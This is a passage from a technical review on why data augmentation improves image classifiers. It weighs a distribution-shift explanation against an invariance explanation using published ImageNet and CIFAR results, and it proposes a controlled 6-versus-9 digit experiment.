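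This explains why the classes that cropping hurt continued to lose accuracy even after Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping their images. Kirichenko and colleagues instead reduced cropping for classes that the network had begun to predict too often, such as "car" in this example. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet.

| Cropping | All classes | 50 affected classes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.79% | 53.93% |
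| Mild for every class | 74.65% | 59.11% |
| None for the classes that lose accuracy | 76.11% | 43.02% |
| Adjusted for 50 over-predicted classes | 76.68% | 56.34% |

Adjusting the over-predicted classes recovered 2.4 points on the affected classes and lost 0.1 points overall. A small vision transformer gained 3.2 points on its affected classes from a similar change to just ten classes. Removing cropping from the affected classes made results on them much worse. One likely reason is that, without crops of the wheel pictures, the training set's close-ups of wheels would come mostly from pictures labelled "car".

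Neither account easily explains this result. A measure of shift for the whole dataset can't show which classes will lose accuracy, and a separate measure for each class could identify the wrong class. Cropping a wheel usually leaves a wheel, so the "wheel" pictures may shift very little, yet that class loses accuracy. A simple version of the invariance account doesn't easily explain the loss either, because cropping usually preserves the label "wheel". The loss comes from crops of cars that no longer show a car, so both accounts need to include how the classes overlap after augmentation.

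*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) reports that mixing also affects classes unequally. Kirichenko and colleagues found that MixUp on CIFAR-100 can increase confusion between related classes. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) measures how much an augmentation widens the range of accuracies across classes, and reports that its training method reduces this effect.

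### Augmentation when some labels are wrong

Unlike most of the work discussed so far, *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) considers training sets in which some of the original labels are wrong. The paper is purely theoretical and covers dynamic augmentation, with test data from either the same source as the training data or new sources.

One result concerns how much label noise gradient descent can tolerate. Let $\eta$ be the share of wrong labels, $\varepsilon$ the acceptable error, $\sigma$ the fastest rate at which the loss can change and $\Delta_y$ the average size of the label errors. For a convex loss, the conditions without and with augmentation are

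$$\eta < \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma\Delta_y} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \eta < \frac{\varepsilon - \sigma\Delta_x}{\sigma\Delta_y},$$

where $\Delta_x$ is the average distance that augmentation moves an input. With $\sigma = \Delta_y = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the limit is 30% wrong labels without augmentation. If augmentation moves the inputs by 0.1 on average, the limit falls to 20%.

Zheng and Teng's bounds don't establish their conclusion that the risks of augmentation under label noise may outweigh the benefits. The bounds include a penalty for every movement of an input, whether or not it changes the correct answer, and they assume that augmentation doesn't increase the effective number of examples. Augmentation can therefore only loosen the bounds, and a looser upper bound doesn't show that the actual error is higher.

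They also give conditions under which augmentation increases or reduces the error caused by noisy labels. One condition for harm assumes that every classifier changes its answer when an input moves further than a certain distance. This assumption rules out the benefit that the invariance account proposes, which is invariance to large changes such as mirroring.

Another pair of conditions can never be met as stated. Both require two average distances between classifiers to differ by at least $2v$. But every classifier's output is assumed to lie between 0 and $v$, so neither distance can exceed $v$, and neither can the difference between them.

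Zheng and Teng consider the case where test data come from new sources. They prove that augmentation can't make the training sources more different from one another, and usually makes them more alike. They see this as a risk because it may make the best classifier for each source harder to find. But it could also help. If photographs from two hospitals differ only in colour, random colour changes remove a difference that has nothing to do with the diagnosis.

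Zheng and Teng acknowledge that they didn't test their conditions. They rely on earlier experiments by Pereira and colleagues (2022), which they say found that augmentation could greatly improve accuracy even with 80% wrong labels, if the errors followed simple patterns such as random replacement. They call this surprising because learning usually requires a noise rate below one half, but that limit applies to two classes. With ten classes and wrong labels spread evenly over the other nine, the correct label still appears 20% of the time and each wrong one only about 9%.

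The gains were small, and sometimes negative, when the wrong labels depended on the content of the pictures. Such errors may be harder to overcome because they form a consistent pattern. If many pictures of wolves are labeled "dog", cropping and flipping them produces more pictures of wolves labeled "dog".

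## Do augmented networks become invariant, and does that explain the gain?

According to the invariance account, augmentation makes a network less sensitive to the changes it trains on, and this lower sensitivity is what raises accuracy. Researchers can test these two claims separately. Measurements support the first, although the invariance is often narrow. The evidence for the second is mixed, because some methods of making a network invariant raise its accuracy and others don't.

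### Measuring invariance

The simplest measure counts changed answers. If $\hat y(x)$ is the label that a network gives to image $x$, its sensitivity to a transformation $T$ is

$$P\big(\hat y(T(x)) \neq \hat y(x)\big).$$

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, also measured how much the probability of the originally predicted class changes. The two measures can give different results. If the probability of "cat" falls from 0.51 to 0.49 and "dog" becomes the most probable class, the prediction changes but the probability moves by only 0.02. A fall from 0.95 to 0.55 moves the probability by 0.4 without changing the prediction.

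A stricter test of invariance uses the worst-case shift. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) defines consistency as the share of answers that stay the same under a random shift, and adversarial robustness as the share of images whose answer stays the same under every allowed shift. If exactly one of eight allowed shifts changes the answer for each image, consistency is 87.5% and adversarial robustness is zero.

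Other measures look inside the network. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, take the embedding $f(x)$, the list of numbers that a network computes just before its final classification, and calculate

$$\text{invariance} = \frac{b - d\big(f(x), f(T(x))\big)}{b}.$$

Here $d$ is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two embeddings, and $b$ is the distance between the embeddings of two randomly chosen images, one of them transformed. If a shift moves an embedding by 0.1 and $b$ is 0.5, the score is 0.8.

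Cosine distance can mislead when a layer's responses are all large and positive. The responses $(11, 9)$ and $(9, 11)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but their correlation is −1 because one rises where the other falls. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert, 2023) therefore uses correlation to compare layers.

None of these measures uses the correct labels. A network that outputs "cat" for every picture is perfectly invariant, so a high invariance score doesn't imply high accuracy.

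### One-pixel shifts

Azulay and Weiss found that pretrained ImageNet networks sometimes change their answer when a picture moves by one pixel, a shift people can't see. This happened even though training had included random crops, which made a network as likely to train on the shifted picture as on the original. With test pictures cropped as in training, moving the crop by one pixel changed the answers of three common types of network 5% to 14% of the time. With the pictures shrunk and placed on a black background instead, a one-pixel move changed the answers 11% to 29% of the time.

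Their explanation is that augmentation teaches partial invariance. The network learns to ignore shifts of its training pictures and of pictures that resemble them, but training doesn't teach it to ignore shifts of anything else. ImageNet photographs are quite uniform. For example, nearly all the Tibetan terriers appear in close-up with the face in the middle. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the network's answer on test pictures with close matches in the training set, but it changed the answer nearly 30% of the time on the least typical pictures, even though the researchers had cropped all of them as in training.

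They tested this explanation by training networks on CIFAR-10 pictures that were either unaltered, shrunk and placed at random positions on a black background, or enlarged and cropped. Each augmentation made the network more stable mainly for the picture sizes that augmentation produced. They found no sign that the networks had learned to ignore shifts in general.

The design of the networks also partly explains their lack of invariance. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, which should make it invariant to shifts, but most such networks skip positions between layers to save computation. One of the tested networks ends up keeping one position in 60 in each direction, so it is exactly invariant to only one shift in 3,600. A CIFAR-10 network that skipped no positions was perfectly invariant to shifts, even for image sizes it had never trained on. Its accuracy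 was about 80%, much the same as that of a similar network with skipping, so perfect shift invariance added little or no accuracy here.

Larger models and datasets have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. Shifman and Weiss tested DINOv2, a large network trained without labels, and found that a random one-pixel shift changed its predicted class 2.4% of the time. Its embeddings were less stable. The researchers used them to find each picture's nearest match among 1,300 images of the same class, and for 38% of pictures, at least one possible one-pixel shift changed the match.

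They then made the network more invariant to shifts without retraining it. Their method scores every smaller crop of a picture by a fixed rule and classifies only the crop with the highest score, so a picture and its shifted copy usually yield the same crop. This cut the 38% to about 5%, but accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7% on a sample of 1,000 images, perhaps because the crop discards part of the picture.

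### Where the invariance comes from

Bouchacourt and colleagues compared untrained versions of a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer with versions trained on ImageNet, with and without augmentation. Training on unaugmented images produced most of the invariance to shifts and to changes in appearance, such as brightness. Standard augmentation, with random resized crops and flips, raised invariance to shifts slightly and invariance to scale hardly at all. Training reduced invariance to rotation and shear.

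Yet crops raised accuracy a lot. The table shows the results for the ResNet-18 when the researchers randomized the position and size of crops separately.

| Training augmentation | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.49% |
| Crop of random size, always central | 67.84% |
| Crop of fixed size, random position | 67.93% |
| Random shift of up to 30% | 69.14% |
| Crop of random size and position | 70.05% |

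Random shifts alone provide 5.7 of the 6.6 points gained by the full augmentation. Crops of random size add 4.4 points on their own, although standard augmentation barely changed measured scale invariance. Either a small increase in average invariance improves accuracy a lot, or crops also help in another way. The first is possible because a small average increase can include large changes on the few pictures that a network finds difficult. The comparison is also incomplete, since the researchers measured invariance only for the full augmentation and not for its separate parts.

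Bruintjes and colleagues found an almost perfect rank correlation between accuracy and translation invariance in the final layer across six ImageNet networks, but this is a small sample and the networks differ in many other ways. In a more controlled experiment, they trained one type of network on CIFAR-10 with different augmentations. Random crops and RandAugment raised translation invariance from the middle layers onwards, while flips and CutMix had no clear effect. CutMix usually improves accuracy on this dataset, so its benefit must have another source, perhaps learning to recognise partly hidden objects.

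Augmentation can also preserve information about a transformation. An equivariant representation keeps this information because it changes in a predictable way with the input. For example, when the picture shifts, the pattern of responses shifts with it. In *SEIS* (2026), training with combinations of shifts, rotations and similar changes raised an equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62 and also raised invariance.

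### What happens to clean images

To find out how augmentation changes a network's responses to clean images, He and colleagues trained networks with various augmentations and compared how their hidden layers responded to the same 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 test images.

Two networks can arrange the pictures in the same pattern while using different neurons, so the comparison has to ignore superficial differences. The researchers put each network's responses into a matrix with one row per picture, centred it at zero and scaled it to unit length. They then rotated or reflected one matrix to match the other as well as possible. For the resulting matrices $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, the shape distance is the angle that remains,

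$$\rho = \arccos\Big(\max_{O}\, \operatorname{Tr}\big[Z_2^\top Z_1 O\big]\Big),$$

where $O$ ranges over rotations and reflections. Suppose one network places three pictures at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and another places them at $(5,5)$, $(5,7)$ and $(3,5)$. The second triangle is the first one turned, doubled in size and moved, so the distance is zero.

The representations moved along an ordered path as the augmentation became stronger. A linear model could use a network's responses to clean pictures alone to predict how much noise the network had trained with. The order disappeared without the rotation step, even though the networks had started from the same initial parameters. Weak augmentation changed the representations about as much as a different random seed did. For patches of random noise, the effect of augmentation became clearly larger than that of the seed once the noise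 had a standard deviation of about 0.2.

Eight types of augmentation moved the representations in directions roughly 60° to 81° apart. The space has about a million dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to 90° apart, so these directions are partly aligned. Related types, such as rotation and shear, tended to have more similar directions. This fits Marcu and Prügel-Bennett's view that the kind of shift matters as well as its size.

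It doesn't explain why accuracy rises, because the distance ignores labels and a harmful augmentation could also follow an orderly path. He and colleagues do report one link to accuracy. When they averaged the predictions of networks trained with two types of augmentation, the gain tended to be larger for types at wider angles. Different augmentations probably lead to different mistakes, but the angle can't show which single augmentation gives the best classifier.

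### Building the invariance in

If augmentation helps only by teaching an invariance, a network that has the invariance by design should do as well without augmentation. Geiping and colleagues tested this for horizontal flips on CINIC-10, using three modifications of a ResNet-18.

Prediction averaging runs the network on both a picture and its mirror image, during training and testing, and averages the two predictions. Orbit selection uses a fixed rule to choose one picture from each mirrored pair and gives the network only that one. With arrowheads, the rule might keep the version that points left. The third design, E2CNN, constrains the filters so that mirroring the input changes the internal responses in a fixed way, which allows the final output to stay the same.

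All three beat an ordinary network trained without flips. They did worse than one trained with random flips on small and medium datasets, but caught up on large ones. Geiping and colleagues conclude that augmentation has a regularising effect beyond invariance, and that this effect matters less with more data.

However, the designs may have their own drawbacks. Under orbit selection, the rule can mirror one of two nearly identical pictures but not the other before the network receives them. Prediction averaging makes only the combined prediction invariant, and the network's separate predictions for a picture and its mirror image can still differ widely.

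In other tasks, built-in symmetry can outperform augmentation even with little data. *Scale-Equivariant Deep Learning for 3D Data* (2023) describes networks that outline brain tumours in three-dimensional scans and are scale-equivariant, meaning that their output changes predictably when a scan is resized. Without augmentation, one such network scored 0.882 for overlap with the correct outline, on a scale from 0 to 1, while an ordinary network with augmentation scored 0.846. The reported spreads exceed 0.1, so the difference between the averages is uncertain, but the scale-equivariant networks also did considerably better when trained on few scans. Augmentation still helped them, partly by making training more stable.

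### Rewarding invariance directly

Botev, Bauer and De (2022), in *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning*, kept the augmented images the same and varied how strongly training rewarded invariance. They sampled up to 16 altered versions of each image at a time and compared three ways of combining them in the loss. The first calculates a loss for each version and averages the losses, as ordinary augmentation does over many steps. The second averages the predicted probabilities and the third averages the raw scores behind them, and each then calculates a single loss.

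The difference matters because an average can hide variation between versions of an image. If two versions get scores of 4 and 0 for the correct class, the average is 2, the same as if both had scored 2. Training on the average score therefore doesn't encourage the network to score both versions equally. Training on the average loss does, because the version with a score of 0 incurs a high loss.

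The researchers then added a penalty on disagreement. For $K$ versions of an image with predicted class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, it is the average KL divergence over all ordered pairs:

$$\frac{1}{K^2-K}\sum_{j\neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_j\,\|\,p_k).$$

If a network gives "cat" and "truck" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for one version of an image and 0.5 each for another, the penalty is about 0.44. If the predictions are identical, the penalty is zero. The table shows accuracy on a single central crop of each test image.

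| Dataset and objective | Average the losses | Average the probabilities | Average the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, no penalty | 75.0% | 72.5% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-100, with penalty | 75.9% | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet, no penalty | 79.3% | 76.6% | 69.6% |
| ImageNet, with penalty | 80.1% | 80.4% | 80.4% |

The penalty made predictions more alike and removed nearly all the differences between the three methods, which is some of the best evidence for the invariance account. Each column uses the same augmentations with and without the penalty, so a change in the distribution shift can't explain the gain. A smaller part of the gain could come from ordinary regularisation, because a network can also reduce the penalty by becoming less confident in all its predictions. The ImageNet figures come from single runs, but the CIFAR-100 gains are several times larger than the spread between runs.

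These results may also explain why prediction averaging did poorly in the experiments with flips. The combined prediction was invariant, but training did little to make the network give the right answer for each version of an image. This explanation is uncertain because the effect of averaging depends on the network. Botev and colleagues mostly used networks without batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales responses using the other images in the batch. They also reproduced an earlier finding that averaging probabilities helps a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation.

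### One rotated image per class

Geiping and colleagues designed another test in which augmented images could never occur in the data. They took one picture from each CIFAR-10 class and made ten new classes, each consisting of rotated copies of a single picture. The network was trained on some angles and tested on the same ten pictures at other angles. They then augmented the training set with flips and random crops. Neither can turn a picture into a rotated copy of itself, so the augmented images lay outside both the training and test distributions.

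Both augmentations still helped, and crops reduced the error greatly. This is hard to reconcile with a minimal-shift account if a small shift means that augmented images could have come from the original distribution. A defender of the account could measure shift by affinity instead, since a network trained on rotated pictures might still recognise cropped ones, but the researchers didn't report affinity.

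This result is consistent with the invariance account, but the account doesn't clearly predict it. A crop doesn't change which of the ten pictures is shown, so the invariance is useful in the sense defined at the start. But the test pictures are never cropped, so a network doesn't benefit directly from that invariance. It may benefit indirectly because rotation also shifts most parts of a picture. A turn of 6 degrees moves a detail 10 pixels from the centre by about one pixel, so a network that tolerates small shifts may be better at recognising pictures at angles between those it trained on. Crops could also help simply by making the few training pictures harder to memorise.

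The researchers then tested the same networks on rotated versions of other photographs from the ten original classes. Crops were especially helpful on these images. The invariance account explains this result more easily, because animals and vehicles appear in different positions in new photographs, and tolerating shifts helps a network recognise them.

### Gradient noise and flat minima

Geiping and colleagues think much of the remaining benefit comes from randomness in the training steps. They measured how much the gradient varies between batches at the end of training, after correcting for differences in the scale of the network's filters. They also measured how far they could move the trained parameters in random directions before the loss on clean images reached 1. A larger distance means a flatter minimum.

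To separate the effect of randomness from that of the augmentation itself, they varied how they drew the altered images during training. They either drew new versions each time or reused four fixed versions of each image. In some runs, they also put several versions of an image into the same batch, which averages out some of the noise. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Gradient noise | Flatness |
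|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Flips and crops, new versions | 24.7 | 16.3 |
| Flips and crops, new versions, several per batch | 15.7 | 11.9 |
| Flips and crops, four fixed versions | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| Flips and crops, four fixed versions, all in one batch | 10.3 | 8.2 |
| TrivialAugment with flips and crops, new versions | 31.3 | 20.1 |

Noisier training generally ended in flatter minima. Flatness also increased with the size of the dataset, and for the weaker augmentations it correlated strongly with the number of real images the augmentation was worth. The researchers see this as a benefit of augmentation beyond invariance.

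Their own figures show that flatness can't be the whole explanation. Four fixed versions made with flips and crops led to a less flat minimum than no augmentation, yet on CINIC-10 the same kind of training set helped about as much as 2.9 times as many real images. TrivialAugment led to relatively flat minima at every dataset size, but its benefit faded on large datasets. In a smaller experiment with another network, MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100, random flips and crops changed neither quantity noticeably, with a flatness of 7.79 compared with 7.78.

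Experiments that reduce the noise support the same conclusion. Botev and colleagues cite work by Fort and colleagues in which using several versions of each image per batch lowered the variance of the gradient and improved test accuracy. Botev and colleagues also found that going from one version to 16 raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 74.1% to 75.0% when they averaged the losses. Measured invariance stayed roughly constant, so this gain probably came from less noisy training. If noise from augmentation were generally helpful, accuracy should have fallen.

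### Training without labels

Augmentation has an even larger role in self-supervised learning, where networks train on images without labels. Many methods show the network two altered views of the same picture and train it to represent them similarly, which explicitly rewards invariance. Researchers long thought such methods needed carefully chosen changes of colour, blur and size.

Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, tested this with the DINOv2 training method. Normally, each view of an image gets its own random crop, colour changes, blur and flips. In a "shared" version, the views were cropped differently but got the same colour changes, blur and flips. The network still trained on many altered images, but it no longer had to match a blurred view to a sharp one or a grey view to a coloured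 one. Its measured invariance was lower, with altered copies having an average cosine similarity of 0.64 instead of 0.69.

Accuracy fell slightly, and the drop was smaller with more data. A simple classifier trained on the network's representations lost 1.3 points on ImageNet when the network had trained on about a million images, and 0.4 points when it had trained on about 140 million. With the larger dataset, even a version that used only crops of a fixed scale and masked patches reached 83.4%, compared with 84.4% for the full set of augmentations. On the smaller dataset, versions without colour changes and blur did much worse than the shared version.

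Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps mainly by increasing the number of different training images, and that enforcing invariance is secondary. That seems right for colour and blur at this scale, but it is too broad a claim about invariance in general, because every version of the experiment used different crops for different views and so still rewarded invariance to position.

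Removing augmentations sometimes helped on other tasks. With crops alone, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 85.1% on traffic signs but fell from 80.1% to 76.9% on company logos. The meaning of a traffic sign often depends on colour and direction, so a network that has become invariant to them is probably at a disadvantage.

Earlier reports that these methods fail without strong augmentation may partly reflect poor tuning. A network trained on ImageNet with only resized crops reached 49.6% accuracy with training settings chosen for large datasets, and 78.7% with settings chosen for ImageNet.

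### Symmetric architectures at larger scale

Physics has exact symmetries, unlike most photographs. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compares an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one, both trained to predict how rigid objects move and collide. Rotating, shifting or mirroring a whole scene, including the direction of gravity, changes the correct prediction in the same way. The equivariant transformer has this symmetry built in.

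With the same amount of computation, the equivariant network needed much less data than the ordinary one. Augmenting the ordinary network's data with random rotations, shifts and reflections closed that gap, as long as training went through the data thousands of times. When every scene appeared only once, augmentation made no difference.

Unlike the experiments with flips, this one gives no sign that augmentation adds anything beyond the symmetry when data are scarce, so it supports the invariance account, extended to include equivariance. It also seems hard to reconcile with the minimal-shift account. Gravity probably always points down in the simulated scenes, and if so, a rotated scene with sideways gravity would be unlike anything in the original data.

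Augmentation didn't remove the other advantage of the equivariant network, which was its more efficient use of computation. With practically unlimited data, the lowest test loss for a training budget of $C$ operations followed

$$L_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}.$$

At $10^{18}$ operations, the equivariant network's loss is about half the ordinary network's. The ordinary network would need roughly 12 times as much computation to match it, by these curves. But the operation count is theoretical, and Brehmer and colleagues found that two networks with the same count could differ by a factor of ten in actual training time. Ordinary transformers are easier to run efficiently, so much of the advantage could disappear in practice.

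The largest budget they tested was $10^{19}$ operations, about a millionth of what the largest language models of the time used, and they studied only one task. They also note that designers of prominent models for protein folding and molecular shapes chose ordinary networks with augmentation, after finding no benefit from equivariant ones.

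## What must an experiment control to separate shift from invariance?

To separate the two accounts, an experiment has to vary how useful an invariance is while keeping the size of the shift fixed. Affinity, the usual measure of shift, makes this difficult because it depends on which invariances the reference model already has.

Researchers calculate affinity by scoring each picture and its altered copy against the same label. If the reference model gives both the same answer, it is right on both or wrong on both, and the pair adds nothing. Only changed answers count, so

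$$\big|\text{affinity}(T)\big| \le P\big(\hat y(T(x)) \neq \hat y(x)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the model's sensitivity to the transformation $T$. Suppose recolouring 1,000 pictures turns 150 right answers into wrong ones, 30 wrong answers into right ones, and 20 wrong answers into different wrong ones. The sensitivity is 20%, and the affinity is −12 points.

If the model is already invariant to a change, the affinity is zero and the model has little left to learn from training with that change. An affinity of −12 points means that the change alters the model's predictions on at least 12% of pictures. Low affinity can therefore mean that the shift is harmful, that the model has a lot to learn, or both. This may be one reason affinity alone predicted accuracy so poorly across several hundred augmentations.

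Low affinity can also come from wrong labels. If an augmentation turns a 6 upside down but keeps the label "6", a reference model that reads it as a 9 is right but is marked wrong. That lowers affinity as much as failing to recognise an upside-down 4, where the model does lack a useful invariance.

### What other distances miss

Measures that don't use the reference model avoid this problem but have others.

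| Measure | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Affinity | The reference model's accuracy on clean and altered pictures | Changes the model ignores, and mistakes that cancel out |
| Pixel distance | Each picture with its own altered copy | Whether the altered picture could occur in the clean data |
| KL divergence, pictures only | How common each picture is | Whether the labels are still correct |
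| KL divergence, pictures with labels | How common each pair of picture and label is | Whether an unfamiliar picture still shows the object |
| FID | Summary statistics of features from an ImageNet network | Labels, and changes that network ignores |

For example, if the clean data contain no blank images and no digits in a certain colour, then printing half of the digits in that colour gives the same KL divergence as blanking out half of them, $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, even though only blanking makes digits illegible. This holds whether or not the divergence includes labels.

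Two augmentations can produce the same pictures and have opposite effects. Suppose a network has to tell 6s from 9s, which are equally common. In the training set, 80% of the 6s are red and the rest green, while 80% of the 9s are green and the rest red. In the test set, colour is independent of the digit. Assume that a 6 turned upside down looks exactly like a 9.

One augmentation swaps red and green, and the other turns the picture upside down, each with probability one half. Both keep the label, and both make red 6s, green 6s, red 9s and green 9s equally common, as they are in the test set. Any measure that compares only pictures therefore gives the same distance for both augmentations, whether to the clean data or to the test data.

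After the colour swap, only shape predicts the label, and a network that learns shape gets every test picture right. After the half-turn, shape does not predict the label, but colour still predicts it 80% of the time. A network that learns colour gets half of the test pictures right, which is no better than guessing.

Affinity differs between the two augmentations, but which one scores lower depends on the reference model. If the model classifies by shape, affinity is zero for the colour swap and −50 points for the half-turn. If it classifies by colour, affinity is −30 points for the colour swap and zero for the half-turn, which therefore looks harmless even though it is very damaging.

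### A matched experiment with 6s and 9s

KL divergence over picture-label pairs ranks these two augmentations correctly, at 0.19 for the colour swap and 0.69 for the half-turn, so a defender of the minimal-shift account could use it to explain the result. To rule this out, an experimenter can make the useful change larger by printing the altered digits in blue, a colour absent from the clean data.

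Another augmentation puts a white mark in a corner that is otherwise always black. Ignoring the mark does no harm, but it doesn't help on the test set, where no picture has one. For each augmentation, the experimenter alters half of the training pictures the network sees.

| Altered copies | KL divergence, pictures only | KL divergence, pictures with labels | Prediction of the invariance account |
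|---|---|---|---|
| Printed in blue | 0.69 | 0.69 | Higher accuracy |
| Marked in a corner | 0.69 | 0.69 | Little change |
| Turned upside down | 0.19 | 0.69 | Accuracy near 50% |

The blue and marked copies match on both measures of shift, so the minimal-shift account predicts similar results for them. The half-turn matches them only when the measure includes labels. It is the smallest shift when the measure includes only pictures, so the minimal-shift account then predicts that it does best. This comparison doesn't need an exact match, because the change expected to help is at least as large a shift as the change expected to hurt.

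The blue copies don't move the training pictures closer to the test pictures, either. The KL divergence of the test pictures from the training pictures rises from 0.22 to 0.92. If accuracy still improves, the reason can't be that the training pictures got closer to the test pictures by this measure.

The experimenter should also report affinity and check whether the reference model relies on shape or colour. With only two classes, affinity may be impossible to match, because a change that preserves the answer rarely lowers accuracy far below one half. Accuracy can fall further in a task with all ten digits.

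### What to measure and what to hold fixed

Before training with an augmentation, the experimenter should measure how often swapping red and green changes the reference model's prediction, and then repeat the measurement on each augmented network. None of the augmentations in the table swaps red and green, so this tests whether the network has learned to ignore colour in general or only to accept blue. The difference matters because Azulay and Weiss found that learned invariance often didn't extend beyond the kind of image used in training.

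A ratio from Dao and colleagues is also useful for measuring invariance in each layer. They divided the average change in a network's features under a transformation by the average change in a network trained without that transformation. If the features move by 0.1 with augmentation and by 0.25 without, the ratio is 0.4, so that layer has become more invariant. The experimenter still has to check accuracy on the transformed pictures, because invariance doesn't guarantee correct answers.

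Several other things should stay the same across the augmentations:

- **Distinct examples.** Each picture has exactly two versions, the original and one altered copy. The network trained on clean data has only one version of each, so the corner mark is a better baseline.
- **Training steps.** Every network trains for the same number of steps, with the same batch size and the same number of versions of a picture per batch.
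- **Labels.** Each picture keeps one unmixed label, because mixing the labels can change accuracy by itself.
- **Schedule.** The altered copies appear at the same rate until the end of training, because finishing on clean data can change the result.

### Imposing the invariance without altering the pictures

Another control is a network that has the invariance by design, as in the earlier tests with horizontal flips. One simple version adds the red and green channels in its first layer, so a red 6 and a green 6 give the rest of the network the same input. The training pictures are left unchanged.

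Other ways of imposing invariance are less suitable as a control. A constraint that requires similar outputs for altered copies still uses those copies, and *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* shows that such a constraint implies an augmentation distribution of its own. Feature averaging also uses altered copies, since it averages a network's responses over them. It may still be a better choice than augmentation in practice, since *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) ranks theoretical bounds for the two methods and concludes that averaging at test time is better.

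Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, deliberately built a network with a partly wrong invariance. It gives the same answer for a digit under any combination of quarter turns and mirror flips. Half-turns illustrate the three cases they distinguish. The invariance is correct for a 0, which is still a 0 after the turn, and incorrect for a 6, which becomes a 9. It is extrinsic for a 4, which becomes a shape that does not occur in the data.

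They also prove a lower limit on an invariant network's error. The network has to give the same answer to all versions of a picture, so it does best by choosing the most common label among them. If 6s and 9s each make up a tenth of the data and turn into each other exactly, the network must get at least 10% of all digits wrong. The table shows the accuracies they measured.

| Digits and network | All digits | 6 | 9 | 2 |
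|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed, ordinary | 96.62% | 94.93% | 96.13% | 97.06% |
| Printed, invariant | 92.50% | 63.08% | 76.17% | 96.94% |
| Handwritten, ordinary | 98.21% | 97.99% | 96.81% | 98.62% |
| Handwritten, invariant | 96.15% | 93.71% | 95.34% | 91.84% |

The error on printed digits was 7.5%, slightly below the supposed minimum, probably because a rotated 9 differs a little from a 6 in some fonts. Among handwritten digits, 2s were affected most, which Wang and colleagues attribute to flipped 2s looking like 5s.

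This is good evidence that a wrong invariance is harmful in itself. Both networks trained on unaltered pictures, so a distribution shift can't explain the loss.

The extrinsic case is less clear. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) suggests that this kind of invariance may help a network learn, but Wang and colleagues found a case where it hurt. A simulated robot had to push one object to the left and another to the right, in a workspace whose two sides were different shades of grey. An ordinary network succeeded 99.5% of the time, but one with built-in mirror symmetry succeeded only 71.5% of the time. The symmetric network couldn't tell left from right directly, so it had to learn to distinguish the sides by their shades. An invariance can therefore remove an easy clue to the correct answer even when it leaves every correct answer unchanged.

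### How to read the results

| Result | Minimal-shift account | Invariance account |
|---|---|---|
| Blue copies help, the mark does little and half-turns hurt | Evidence against | Evidence for |
| All three hurt by similar amounts | Evidence for, if labels count | Evidence against |
| Half-turns do best | Evidence for, if only pictures count | Evidence against |
| Blue copies and the mark help equally | Doesn't explain the gain | Evidence against; regularisation or gradient noise is more likely |
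| Blue copies help, but swapping red and green changes as many answers as before | Evidence against | Evidence against |
| Blue copies reduce sensitivity to colour, but accuracy stays the same | No clear evidence | The network learned the invariance without benefiting from it |
| The network that ignores colour by design does as well as one trained with blue copies | Can't explain the gain, since the pictures are unaltered | Evidence for |
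| The network that ignores colour by design gains less | No clear evidence | Augmentation probably helps in another way too |

Half-turns will almost certainly do harm, because half of the training pictures are turned and every turned picture has the wrong label for its shape. That harm would count against an explanation based only on the size of the shift, but it wouldn't show that learned invariance causes the usual gains. Comparing the blue copies with the corner mark is more informative about that.

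### How many runs are needed

Networks trained with different random seeds reach different accuracies. If the standard deviation between runs is $\sigma$ and the true difference between two augmentations is $\delta$, the number of runs needed for each augmentation is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a gain of half a point and a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the formula gives 5.6 runs per augmentation. The formula assumes the standard deviation is known exactly, and allowing for uncertainty in it raises the number to seven. Testing four such comparisons at once raises it to about ten.

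Comparing an augmentation's gains on two tasks requires four groups of runs: with and without the augmentation on each task. The difference between the two gains has twice the variance of a single gain, so each group needs about 12 runs, or about 48 in total.

Many published comparisons use too few runs to reliably detect a half-point difference. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett ran each setting five times, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.6 points if the standard deviation is 0.3. In their experiments with pictures from other datasets, the reported spread ranged from 0.10 to 1.86 points. With a spread of 1.86 points, detecting a half-point difference would take more than 200 runs per setting.

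Extra runs don't remove the uncertainty from a finite test set. An accuracy of 95% on 10,000 pictures has a standard error of about 0.2 points, although part of this cancels when two networks are compared on the same pictures. On ordinary photographs, good augmentations typically differ by half a point, but the effects in the experiment with 6s and 9s would probably be much larger.

### Studies that come close

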